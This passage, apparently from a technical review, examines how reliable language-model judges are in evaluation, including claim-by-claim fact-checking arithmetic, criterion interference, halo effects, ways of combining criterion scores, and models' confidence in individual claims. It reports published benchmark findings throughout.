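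Many scoring methods avoid the all-or-nothing rule by reporting the share of claims that the judge flags. If *q* is the true share of false claims, the expected share flagged is *qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*. This is the earlier pass-rate formula, applied to flagged claims instead of passed answers. With *q* = 0.05, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, the judge is expected to flag 0.04 + 0.0475, or 8.75%, of the claims, although only 5% are false.

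In an average, a missed error can offset a false alarm, and random variation shrinks as the number of claims grows. In this example, the standard deviation falls from 3.6 percentage points for 60 claims to about 0.4 for 6,000, but the bias stays at 3.75 points. The lenient judge from the table would give an error rate of about 3.0% for the same text, so one judge makes the text look almost three times as inaccurate as the other does.

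An average can still compare two systems if the judge has the same *s* and *f* on both. If their true error shares are 5% and 10%, the judge with *s* = 0.8 reports 8.75% and 12.5%. The order is right, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.75.

An average score is less reliable when the judge's mistakes are correlated, because they cancel out less. The variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is the number of claims and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts on two claims in the same answer. With 60 claims and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 3.6 to 9.6 points. An all-or-nothing rule, by contrast, does worst when false alarms are independent.

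### Judges that accept wrong answers

Experiments with small models suggest that when a judge has the right answer, it errs more often by accepting wrong solutions than by rejecting correct ones. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 open models with at most 14 billion parameters on solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Each judge was given the known answer and decided whether the solution was correct. The best, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Among the top three judges, 60% to 65% of mistakes came from accepting wrong solutions.

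That split can hide a large difference between the error rates on correct and wrong solutions. If 80% of the solutions were correct, a judge with 89.5% accuracy and this mix of mistakes would reject about 5% of the correct solutions but accept about a third of the wrong ones.

The labels may exaggerate the problem, though. The program that set them marked a solution wrong whenever it could not find a final answer in the text. The top three judges all scored about 88% on a set of easy school science questions and between 79.3% and 79.6% on a test of everyday reasoning, even though they had the answers. Such similar scores suggest that some of their "mistakes" came from correct solutions that the program had mislabelled.

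Instructions can make some judges stricter or more lenient. When Laddha and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B to be lenient, its accuracy fell from 87% to 77% because it accepted more wrong solutions. Phi-4-mini's accuracy fell from 88% to 76% when it was told to be strict and reason at length, because it rejected more correct solutions. When giving one-word verdicts, Qwen3-14B hardly changed under any of the six sets of instructions.

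If judges made their mistakes independently, a majority vote of three judges who are each right about 89% of the time would be right about 97% of the time. The best three-judge jury reached 89.61%, only 0.06 points more than Phi-4 alone, because the top judges mostly got the same items wrong. Mislabelled items would also limit the gain from voting, since no vote can correct them.

### Flags that are not detections

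A judge can also seem more sensitive than it is. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated a customer-support desk where a scripted agent looks up orders and issues refunds. Mohammadi created 300 faulty runs by inserting single faults into correct runs, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, and compared them with 100 correct runs. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply.

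Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type, and it flagged the identical replies from the correct runs just as often. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds. Mohammadi recommends measuring paired discrimination, which is the flag rate on the faulty versions minus the flag rate on the correct ones. Paired discrimination was zero for these four types.

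When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. It was still poor at checking the reply itself. In one type of fault, the agent followed the procedure but added an invented sentence to its reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appears nowhere in the record. The judge caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three in only one of 42 cases. Taking the majority of three verdicts from this model didn't help, because most of its misses occurred in all three. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its sensitivity was 99% even though it couldn't tell faulty runs from correct ones.

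A judge can seem to get better at catching errors as answers get longer, even if it can't tell true claims from false ones. Suppose it flags 5% of claims at random, and a single flagged claim is enough to flag the whole answer. It will then flag 64% of the 20-claim answers that contain an error and 95% of the 60-claim ones. The problem shows up only when the judge is also tested on error-free answers of the same length, which it flags just as often.

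### Claim-by-claim checking as an algorithm

Researchers usually check the facts in a long answer with a five-step pipeline. An example of a text they might check is "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband."

1. **Split.** A model divides the text into claims: that Curie was born in Paris, that she was born in 1867, and that she shared the prize with her husband.
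2. **Make each claim self-contained.** The model replaces "she" with "Marie Curie", so that the claim makes sense alone.
3. **Retrieve evidence.** A program searches an encyclopedia, the web or a set of documents for each claim.
4. **Judge.** A model compares each claim with the evidence. Curie was born in Warsaw, so the claim about Paris fails.
5. **Aggregate.** A program combines the verdicts. The text scores 2 out of 3, or fails under an all-or-nothing rule.

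The method became popular with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, FActScore splits the text into claims, checks each one against a knowledge source and reports the share that the source supports. It assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. The last assumption does not suit many long answers. In medical advice, a wrong dose would lower the score only as much as a wrong publication year.

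*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes SAFE, a 2024 method that uses web searches and adds the step that makes claims self-contained. SAFE also addresses another weakness of FActScore, which gives 100% to an answer with only one safe claim. Its measure, F1@K, combines the share of claims that are supported (precision) with the number of supported claims relative to an expected number K (recall). With K = 20, an answer with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and a score of 0.4. An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.9. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) adopted F1@K and compares each answer with a fixed set of facts to penalise padding as well.

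K is only a number and does not specify which facts an answer needs, so the 12,000-token chemistry report that barely addressed the user's problem could score close to 1 on F1@K.

Later methods changed individual steps. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could settle, using the surrounding sentences as context. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) explains that VeriScore's developers had found that SAFE discarded many claims it could have checked. VeriScore also needs an expected number of claims, and according to *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), it uses the median number extracted from answers in the same dataset.

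*ElementCheck* (2026) describes two successors. VeriFastScore saves time by using a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass. VeriFact (2025) adds missing context to claims before checking them. It also compiles reference facts that a good answer should contain, so it can detect omissions.

*DeepFact* (2026), which is about research reports, gives one verdict per sentence instead of splitting sentences into claims. To compare it with older methods, its developers counted a sentence as unsupported if any of its claims failed. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per claim, this all-or-nothing rule would wrongly reject 23% of correct sentences with five claims, so the comparison may disadvantage the older methods.

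Zhou and colleagues weigh errors by how much they matter. A minor error lowers the score by 3 points out of 100, a major one by 12, and a critical one by 25. A critical error also caps the total at 60. Several false claims that stem from the same mistake count once. To test the scores, experts chose the better response in randomly selected pairs. The scores matched the experts' choices in 73.3% of pairs, compared with 71.3% for a flat penalty per hallucinated claim and 67.8% with no fact-checking. The difference between the weighted scores and the flat penalty was larger in pairs where fact-checking changed which response came out ahead, at 66.1% versus 54.7%.

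### Accuracy per claim in short and long answers

The arithmetic so far assumes that a judge is equally accurate on each claim however long the answer is. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found that this roughly held for short lists of facts. They asked models five related questions, first one at a time and then in a single request. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answers with known facts. On 250 facts from each format, it agreed with a human annotator 92% of the time for the short answers and 94% for the long ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

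Even a judge that is right on 94% of claims would get all five verdicts on a long answer right only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent. With 60 claims, the figure would be about 2%. The test was also easier than checking a report, because the judge was given the five facts to look for and the right answers, and did not have to split the text into claims or search for evidence.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) tested methods that detect false claims without searching for evidence and found that they did no worse on claims that came later in an answer. Few answers in the dataset had more than 12 claims, so the result is weak evidence about very long answers.

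Good model judges now check single claims about as consistently as experts do. The model that checked claims for Zhou and colleagues agreed with the experts' final labels on about 92% of claims, both on whether the agent's record supported a claim and on whether the claim was true. Individual experts agreed with one another on 93% of claims for the first question and 90% for the second. Mistakes therefore add up for an expert who checks hundreds of claims, just as they do for a model.

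A judge's average accuracy can hide differences between types of error. In *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), seven models checked claims about court decisions against the full text, and six were more than 90% accurate. The models were worse at detecting claims that the decision never mentioned than claims that it contradicted. GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted 1.2% of contradicted claims but 9.6% of unmentioned ones. This difference matters in long answers, where most false claims may be of the type that the judge misses more often.

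Errors in the answers themselves also tend to cluster. In the combined requests of Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, a model's chance of getting a fact right fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong facts in a row. This may be partly because some topics are harder than others. Whatever the cause, clustering means that fewer answers contain errors than a formula assuming independent errors predicts.

### What splitting loses

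The verdict on a whole answer can be wrong even if the verdict on every claim is right, because splitting the answer into claims removes information. Some of it is lost in the wording of the claims. For example, "The deposit is refundable if the tenant gives notice by March" can become "The deposit is refundable", which omits the condition. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that a split claim may be true and still misrepresent the original.

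The score also depends on how many claims the splitter makes from each sentence. Suppose an answer has nine true claims and a false sentence saying that someone moved to Berlin in 1921 with a brother. If the splitter makes one claim of that sentence, the answer scores 90%. If it makes three (the move to Berlin, the year and the brother coming along), and all three fail because the move never happened, the same answer scores 75%.

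Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid these problems by using tasks with exactly one correct long output, such as multiplying two matrices. A program can check each number against the correct one, so no model has to split or judge the answer. Most reports and advice, however, have no single correct output.

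Checking claims one by one can also miss omissions, as happens when translations are checked sentence by sentence. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this with 200 questions whose correct answers have several parts. For each question, the judge received the full reference answer and either an exact copy or a version with only half the parts. It had to recognise the half answers as partial.

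GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the half answers when it split the answer under review into claims, 46.5% when it judged the answer as a whole, and 87% when it split the reference answer and looked for each of the reference's claims in the answer under review. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern, with 55.5%, 70% and 95%. Asking explicitly for completeness didn't close the gap between the first two methods. Splitting the answer under review did as well or better on a different task, in which the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference.

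Splitting the reference into facts requires a good reference, and it can be too strict. When models wrote new answers to 50 of the questions, the judges that split the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the uncut answers as complete. Some of these answers probably did leave something out. But if an answer must contain every fact in the reference, each fact is another chance to fail a useful answer, which is the same all-or-nothing problem that arises when every claim in the answer must pass.

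Finally, checking claims separately misses contradictions between them. A medical report might recommend one drug as the first choice in its second chapter and another in its sixth, with a published guideline to support each. Both claims pass, although the reader can't follow both. To catch this, a judge has to compare claims with one another, and 60 claims form 1,770 pairs. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of consistent pairs and its mistakes are independent, it will report at least one contradiction in 83% of consistent answers of this length. Comparing only claims about the same person, drug or quantity leaves far fewer pairs, but it misses conflicts between claims that have no obvious subject in common.

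## What happens when one judge must apply many criteria at once

Although a judge must see two claims together to notice that they conflict, giving it several criteria at once can cause errors, because its verdict on one criterion may affect its verdict on another.

Suppose a rubric for medical answers asks whether the answer gives a dose, whether it warns pregnant patients and whether a layperson could follow it. A developer can put each criterion in its own prompt or list all three in one. The verdict on the dose should be the same either way, because it doesn't depend on the other two questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), includes this independence in its definition of a rubric.

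*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) writes the requirement as an equation. Let M(c, R)[r] be the verdict that judge M gives on criterion r when it grades conversation c against the list R. For any two lists R and R′ that both contain r, an ideal judge satisfies

M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r].

Criterion interference is any violation of this equation. (The study calls it rubric interference, because it uses "rubric" for a single criterion.)

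### Changing the list and keeping the answer

The study describes four tests that change the list of criteria while the answer stays the same. Expansion compares the judge's verdict on a criterion alone with its verdict on the same criterion in the full list. Subsetting compares verdicts from a smaller list with those from a larger list that contains it. Reordering shuffles the list, and noise injection adds criteria from other conversations.

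The hardest material came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, each with its own checklist of yes-or-no criteria. The researchers used at most ten criteria per conversation. The table gives results for Qwen3-32B, the largest judge they tested. The last column shows the share of answers that would keep every verdict if the verdict on each criterion changed independently of the others, calculated as for claims.

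| Comparison | Verdicts unchanged | Answers with every verdict unchanged | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone or in a list of 2 | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Alone or in a list of 4 | 88% | 60% | 61% |
| Alone or in a list of 8 | 88% | 35% | 37% |
| Alone or in the full list (up to 10) | 89% | 36% | 30% for ten criteria |
| Full list, reordered | 90% | 42% | 35% for ten criteria |
| Full list, irrelevant criteria added | 89% | 42% | 32% for ten criteria |

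Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers repeated an evaluation with a different random seed, every judge gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time. Even if 2% of verdicts changed at random, 82% of answers judged on ten criteria would keep all ten verdicts.

The drop from 89% to 36% is mostly due to the same all-or-nothing arithmetic as with claims. The expected figure is 30%, but some answers have fewer than ten criteria, which would raise it toward the observed 36%. The changes therefore seem to be scattered over many answers rather than concentrated in a few that confuse the judge. The 36% is also imprecise because the test set was a tenth of the 500 conversations, so it represents only 18 of 50 answers.

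For Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, judging a criterion alongside one other made its verdict almost as unstable as judging it alongside seven. Shortening a list of yes-or-no criteria from eight to four would therefore hardly make each verdict more stable. List length mattered more for graded criteria. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, the average change in a score grew from 0.20 points in lists of two to 0.36 in lists of eight.

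Score changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. In one example, Qwen3-14B graded an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. With a separate prompt for each criterion, it gave 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability. With all three criteria in one prompt, it gave 4, 2 and 4. The total was 10 both times, but a developer who wanted to know what to fix would have drawn different conclusions from the two sets of scores.

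### Training a judge to ignore the rest of the list

The study's remedy, SARA, uses the judge's own single-criterion judgments as the training target, so it needs no human labels. The judge writes an evaluation against the whole list, and a program splits it into one passage per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each passage with only that criterion in its prompt and computes a probability for every token. Training moves the judge's probabilities, computed with the whole list in its prompt, towards the copy's. This is self-distillation, in which a model learns from a version of itself that has an easier task. A second term in the training objective preserves the format of the verdicts.

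After training, the share of ResearchQA answers for which Qwen3-8B kept every score rose from 22% to 59%. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B's share stayed at 36%. The trained judges also wrote more. Qwen3-32B's evaluations on HealthBench grew from 466 tokens to 762. Before training, it had spent only about 50 tokens on each criterion. It may have been writing too little to judge each one properly, like the judges in the translation experiment that stopped listing errors too early.

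A consistent judge can still be wrong. For example, one that marked every criterion as met would satisfy the equation. The study compared its judges' HealthBench verdicts with GPT-4.1's. Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 73% of criteria when it judged them separately and 77% when it judged them together. After training, the figures fell to 71% and 73%. This judge's separate verdicts were further from GPT-4.1's, and training pulled its joint verdicts towards them. Qwen3-32B agreed on 83% of criteria when it judged them separately and 82% when it judged them together, and training barely changed this. GPT-4.1 is another model judge, so these figures do not measure accuracy, but they give little reason to treat a judge's separate verdicts as the correct ones. The study also acknowledges that seeing related criteria together may help a judge understand what each one means.

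### How often the individual verdicts are right

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested judges' verdicts on individual criteria against human labels. It used 141 instructions containing 653 constraints, which are criteria stated in the instruction. One instruction asks for two sentences that avoid the letter "e". The answer has two sentences but includes the word "tree", so it meets one constraint and breaks the other. Human annotators labelled each constraint as met, partly met or not met, and the judge had to label all of an instruction's constraints in one reply.

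The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 85.8% of the labels. This is hardly better than a program that always answered "met", which would score 85.0% because 555 of the 653 constraints were met. Most of the judges tested scored lower than such a program would.

The judges did detect faults, however, which the always-"met" program cannot do. Macro-F1 shows this better because it averages the F1 scores for the three labels, so the rare labels count as much as the common one. The program would have a macro-F1 of 0.31, while the judges' scores ranged from 0.44 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning. Judges were worst at recognising partly met constraints, which they more often labelled as met. This error would inflate the score of a long answer that touches on every requirement but satisfies some only in part.

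Lee and colleagues also changed the prompt without changing the task, for example by reordering or reformatting the constraints. This changed between 3% and 11% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and often corrected about as many errors as it introduced. Longer lists did not make verdicts less stable. For most judges, verdicts varied most across repeated runs when the instruction had only two constraints, perhaps because each constraint was broader and harder to interpret precisely. Reasoning before answering raised macro-F1 for every judge tested with and without it, but made some judges less stable. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict at least once in five runs on 3% of constraints without reasoning and 14% with it.

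### The halo effect

Researchers have long known that human graders make a related error called the halo effect, in which a general impression makes the scores on separate criteria move together. For example, a teacher who admires an essay's style may also give it a higher mark for argument.

The halo effect, in which a rater's judgment of one criterion influences its scores on others, is hard to measure because scores on separate criteria should move together somewhat. Students who write clear sentences often argue well too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore used a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the rater and the difficulty of the criterion. The difference between the actual and predicted scores is the residual. If a rater's residuals for style and argument rise and fall together from essay to essay, the rater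 shows a halo effect, and the average correlation between residuals measures its size.

Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese school essays on five competencies, and their residuals correlated at 0.26 on average, compared with 0.15 for trained human raters. The difference was just above the 0.10 threshold set in advance. But the human raters had scored different essays, in English, on different criteria.

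Sunkavalli added a check that was not in the registered plan. Eleven judges scored two sets of the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and Sunkavalli analyzed the judges and humans together in one statistical model per set. On one set, the judges' median halo was 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No judge's halo exceeded the higher human value on either set. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that judges show more halo than trained raters, and considers the question unresolved.

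That caution seems right, because the human figures depend heavily on the method. When the statistical model covered only the human raters, the same people's halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. In the joint model, eleven judges may outweigh two people in estimating each essay's quality. Any consistent disagreement between the people and the judges could then appear in the people's residuals and look like a halo.

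In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four judges compare models' answers to the Arena-Hard questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria exceeded 0.93, and the researchers concluded that the judges could not tell the criteria apart. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a "criteria entanglement bias", in which a judge gives similar scores on all criteria. They tested for it by having another model rewrite answers to exploit the bias and counting how often the score rose by a set amount.

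Neither study asked trained people to score the same answers on the same criteria, so neither shows that judges mix up criteria more than people do. A correlation of 0.93 could partly reflect real quality, since a stronger model tends to write answers that are both more correct and more complete. The judges that Feuer and colleagues tested, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are also old.

Judges do have some halo, though, and separate prompts reduce it. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges score each competency in its own call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges showed less halo. The reduction matters most when someone reads the individual scores, for example to tell a student what to work on.

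### From criterion scores to an overall verdict

Correct verdicts on every criterion do not settle which of two answers is better, because that also depends on how much each criterion counts. If the rubric does not include weights, the judge has to choose them.

Feuer and colleagues measured how closely a judge's overall verdict followed its own scores. They fitted the equation

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error,

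where each β is the weight that best fits the judge's verdicts, and also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. They then calculated how much of the variance in the overall verdicts the scores left unexplained. It was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 71% with reasoning and about 90% without. The average was about 55%.

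Some of the unexplained variation may be legitimate. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should weigh in each domain, so correctness might count for more in a programming question than in a request for a poem. An equation with one set of weights for all 500 questions would leave that difference unexplained. The result also fits poorly with a pure halo effect. If one general impression drove all five scores, it should drive the overall verdict too, and the scores would predict the verdict well. The overall verdicts must also reflect something else, whether changing weights, unlisted considerations or noise, and the scores alone don't show which.

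*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the rubric leaves the winner open. In one example, the question is how to get to a campus. One answer names two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. The other picks a single option and stays within 12 words. The rubric has one criterion for each of these four features, so each answer meets two. If the two criteria the first answer meets weigh 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the first answer wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, it loses by the same margin.

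The TradeoffBench benchmark tests a judge's ability to combine criteria separately from its ability to read answers. In its controlled test, the judge sees only a list showing which of two answers did better on each of five criteria, not the answers themselves. Under the prompt's rules, an answer wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The judge may not invent weights or count which answer wins more criteria. If each answer is better on at least one criterion, the judge must call the case undetermined.

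Six open models without reasoning were right whenever one answer was at least as good on every criterion, and whenever the two were equal. But they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, where each answer was better on at least one criterion. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer again when the two answers were swapped. That answer was always the one that won more criteria, even though the prompt had forbidden deciding that way. Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem, with only 2 violations in 9,720 judgments by three models on a similar test.

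A model that can follow a rule for combining criteria may still apply its own when the prompt gives none. GPT-6.1-sol read the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. It never picked a winner when the prompt contained the explicit rule. When the prompt did not say how the criteria trade off, it picked one in 176 of 400 cases (44%), and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption it had used. Picking a winner is not an error in itself if nobody has ruled it out, and people often do it, but a user can't see that the rubric left the question open and that the model's own priorities decided it.

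Pan, Xia and colleagues recommend that developers state the trade-off rule and have a program apply it to the criterion scores. This makes the final step transparent but cannot correct wrong scores. When four people agreed that one answer was better on some criteria and worse on others, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 cases under the explicit rule. It followed the rule each time, but its scores did not show the conflict that the four people saw.

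Even when all the scores come from people, the rule's results depend heavily on whose scores it uses. In MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judge each pair of answers, the same rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of comparisons when it used that person's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of the other three.

### One call for each criterion, or one for the whole list

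Criterion interference and the halo effect both seem to be reasons to judge each criterion in its own call. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricEval* that this was more accurate than judging the whole list at once. Their benchmark tests judges on 3,486 verdicts, each on whether an answer meets a single criterion. On the harder ones, GPT-4o's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and on unmet criteria) was only 56%, when guessing gives 50%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 83%.

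The benchmark's design favours separate calls, however. Four models first judged each full list in one pass, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed. The same four models then judged each of these criteria separately, and their unanimous verdicts became the labels for the easier items. So the benchmark consists of cases that are difficult for whole-list judging, and many of its labels come from separate judging. Human annotators agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160.

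*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because its human labels do not depend on either method. It covers nine sets of material, including chemistry answers, essays by language learners, chatbot replies and dialogues, which required 5,003 verdicts in total. Three low-priced judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged everything both ways.

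Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), only four showed a significant difference in accuracy. Judging the whole list at once raised accuracy by about 6 points in two of them and lowered it by about 5 points in the other two. In 16 more, the data were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points, and the remaining seven were inconclusive. Both gains came from the learner essays, which the judges tended to mark too harshly. Luna and Gemini were more lenient when they judged the whole list, which brought their marks closer to the human ones. However, Luna's accuracy on one essay criterion, cohesion, fell from 45% to 33%.

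Accuracy can stay level while many individual verdicts change, if a change of format introduces as many errors as it corrects. That would reconcile this result with the interference found on HealthBench, and it matches the balance between corrections and new errors that Lee and colleagues often observed.

Separate calls took 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.82 times as much for Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini and 1.23 times for DeepSeek. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, including its reasoning, and it has to write about every criterion either way. The gap widens as the list of criteria grows. For Gemini, separate calls cost 1.33 times as much with two criteria per answer and 2.47 times as much with ten.

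These figures come from short material. In the seven sets with graded criteria, the longest item had 1,114 words, and no list in the cost comparison averaged more than ten criteria. With a long report and a long rubric, separate calls would repeat the whole report for every criterion, so input would make up much more of the bill. Caching helps most if the report comes before the criterion in the prompt, because a cache can reuse only the text that prompts share from the beginning. Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts put the criterion first, so nearly every answer sent to Luna was billed at full price each time.

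## How well a model can tell which parts of its own answer are wrong

Checking every claim or criterion in its own call is expensive, and most of the money goes to parts of the answer that are correct. If a model's confidence were lowest where its answer is wrong, a checker could start there. In a report with 60 claims, six of them false, a dozen well-chosen checks might find most of the errors. This only works if the model's confidence separates true claims from false ones within a single answer, which is harder than telling an easy question from a difficult one.

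### Three ways to obtain confidence

Token probabilities are a by-product of writing the answer. Suppose a model writes the year 1867 as two tokens, "18" with a probability of 0.9 and "67" with a probability of 0.5. A program can average these to get 0.7, or multiply them to get 0.45, the probability of the whole year. (Researchers usually add the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the same ranking as multiplying.)

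A developer can show the model its finished answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True" as opposed to "False", which researchers call P(True). The developer can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, which is possible even if the provider hides token probabilities.

A token's probability depends on the text before it, including any mistakes. If a biography wrongly says someone was born in Paris, "French" becomes a likely word for their nationality. A true statement can also get a low probability if it can be worded in several ways. P(True) and the model's stated numerical confidence ratings are meant to measure truth directly, but they depend on how the question is worded and how the model was trained to express uncertainty.

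A model's confidence can be well calibrated without showing which of its claims are wrong. A model that is 90% confident in every claim and right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong claims.

### Self-evaluation of short answers

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and short programs. It measured P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. With 20 worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. Without examples, it was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. The examples improved calibration more than they improved the model's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Still, answers with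 a P(True) above 50% were correct much more often than answers in general.

The models also tended to overrate the plausibility of their own answers. Models of every size classified answers from smaller models more easily than answers from larger ones. This could be overconfidence, but Kadavath and colleagues note that a model's own answers may be harder to judge than answers from elsewhere because they lie close to the limit of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

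Showing the model five of its answers to the same question before asking about one of them improved its judgments of short answers, but helped less with programs and worked mathematics solutions. P(True) was a single score for the whole text, so it could not be used to identify which line of these longer answers was wrong.

Current models are good at telling which of their short answers are wrong. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions. The confidence each model stated with its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude. Asking each model in a second call for the probability that its answer was true gave 0.92 for DeepSeek and 0.96 for Claude. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight,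 so these small differences mean little.

Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning changed the scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. A fourth signal, agreement among repeated answers, did worse, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79. For six of the 17 errors, the model gave the same wrong answer three more times.

Meyer and colleagues also tried 100 claims from short biographies. A model judge compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted, but a manual check overturned 15 of these verdicts. Such labeling errors can easily spoil the test, because when a judge marks a true claim as false, the writing model's justified confidence in it looks like overconfidence. The corrected set had only five false claims, too few to measure anything precisely.

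Amit and colleagues calculated how much random labelling errors distort AUROC. If correct and incorrect items are equally common, and a share *e* of the labels is wrong, a true AUROC of *A* moves towards 0.5 by about *e* × |2*A* − 1|. With 10% of labels wrong, a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.82. Errors that are not random, such as those caused by a misconception the judge and the writer share, can distort AUROC in either direction.

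### Ranking the parts of one long answer

SALT, a benchmark of single-answer tasks that Amit and colleagues built, avoids labelling errors. A program generates the problems, so models cannot have memorised the answers. Models multiply matrices, predict what a piece of code will output, deduce which logical variables are true, list all the words of one kind in a passage, write the complement of a DNA sequence, and calculate a Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of another.

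The main results cover more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The six tasks have 1,748 problems, with answers divided into 54,797 units. A unit is the smallest part of an answer that can be right or wrong by itself, such as one number in a matrix. Answers average 31 units, ranging from about three in matrix multiplication to 97 in the DNA task. Most are therefore longer than a trivia answer but shorter than a report.

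Amit and colleagues measure ranking in two ways. Macro-AUROC pools the units from all answers, while micro-AUROC compares units only within the same answer. The two results can differ greatly. Suppose a model has 90% confidence in all ten units of an easy answer, nine of them correct, and 30% confidence in all ten units of a hard answer, one of them correct. Pooling the units gives an AUROC of 0.90 (with ties counted as half), because most correct units come from the easy answer. Within each answer, the AUROC is 0.5. A reader can use these confidence scores to tell which answer is worse, but not which units within an answer are wrong.

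On SALT, micro-AUROC for many models fell between 0.45 and 0.7. The confidence scores of correct and incorrect units largely overlapped. In the report with 60 claims, six of them false, checking 12 claims at random would find 1.2 errors on average. Checking the 12 claims with the lowest confidence would find about 1.8 errors at an AUROC of 0.6 and about 4.6 at an AUROC of 0.9, if the confidence scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width.

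When results were pooled across answers, confidence separated correct from incorrect lines, such as the rows of a matrix, more reliably than it separated correct from incorrect single units. It may therefore be more useful for choosing which passage to reread than for finding the wrong word. The difference in reliability was small for DNA and large for word lists.

These ranking results come from token probabilities, as do SALT's results on calibration and reasoning. Amit and colleagues also tested prompted self-evaluation, using both P(True) and stated numbers, and it did significantly worse than token probabilities at ranking and calibration. They had the model score all the units of its answer in one prompt. Asking about each unit separately might have worked better, since judges often do poorly when they have to report on many things at once.

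Multiplying the token probabilities in each unit gave a better ranking of the units than the other formulas, including the average. One reason may be that a product falls as the number of tokens grows. A five-digit number takes more tokens than a one-digit number and is also harder to calculate, so the product partly reflects difficulty. That would help in a multiplication task, but a long, detailed sentence in a report is not necessarily less likely to be true than a short one.

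### Confidence and accuracy drift apart as the answer grows

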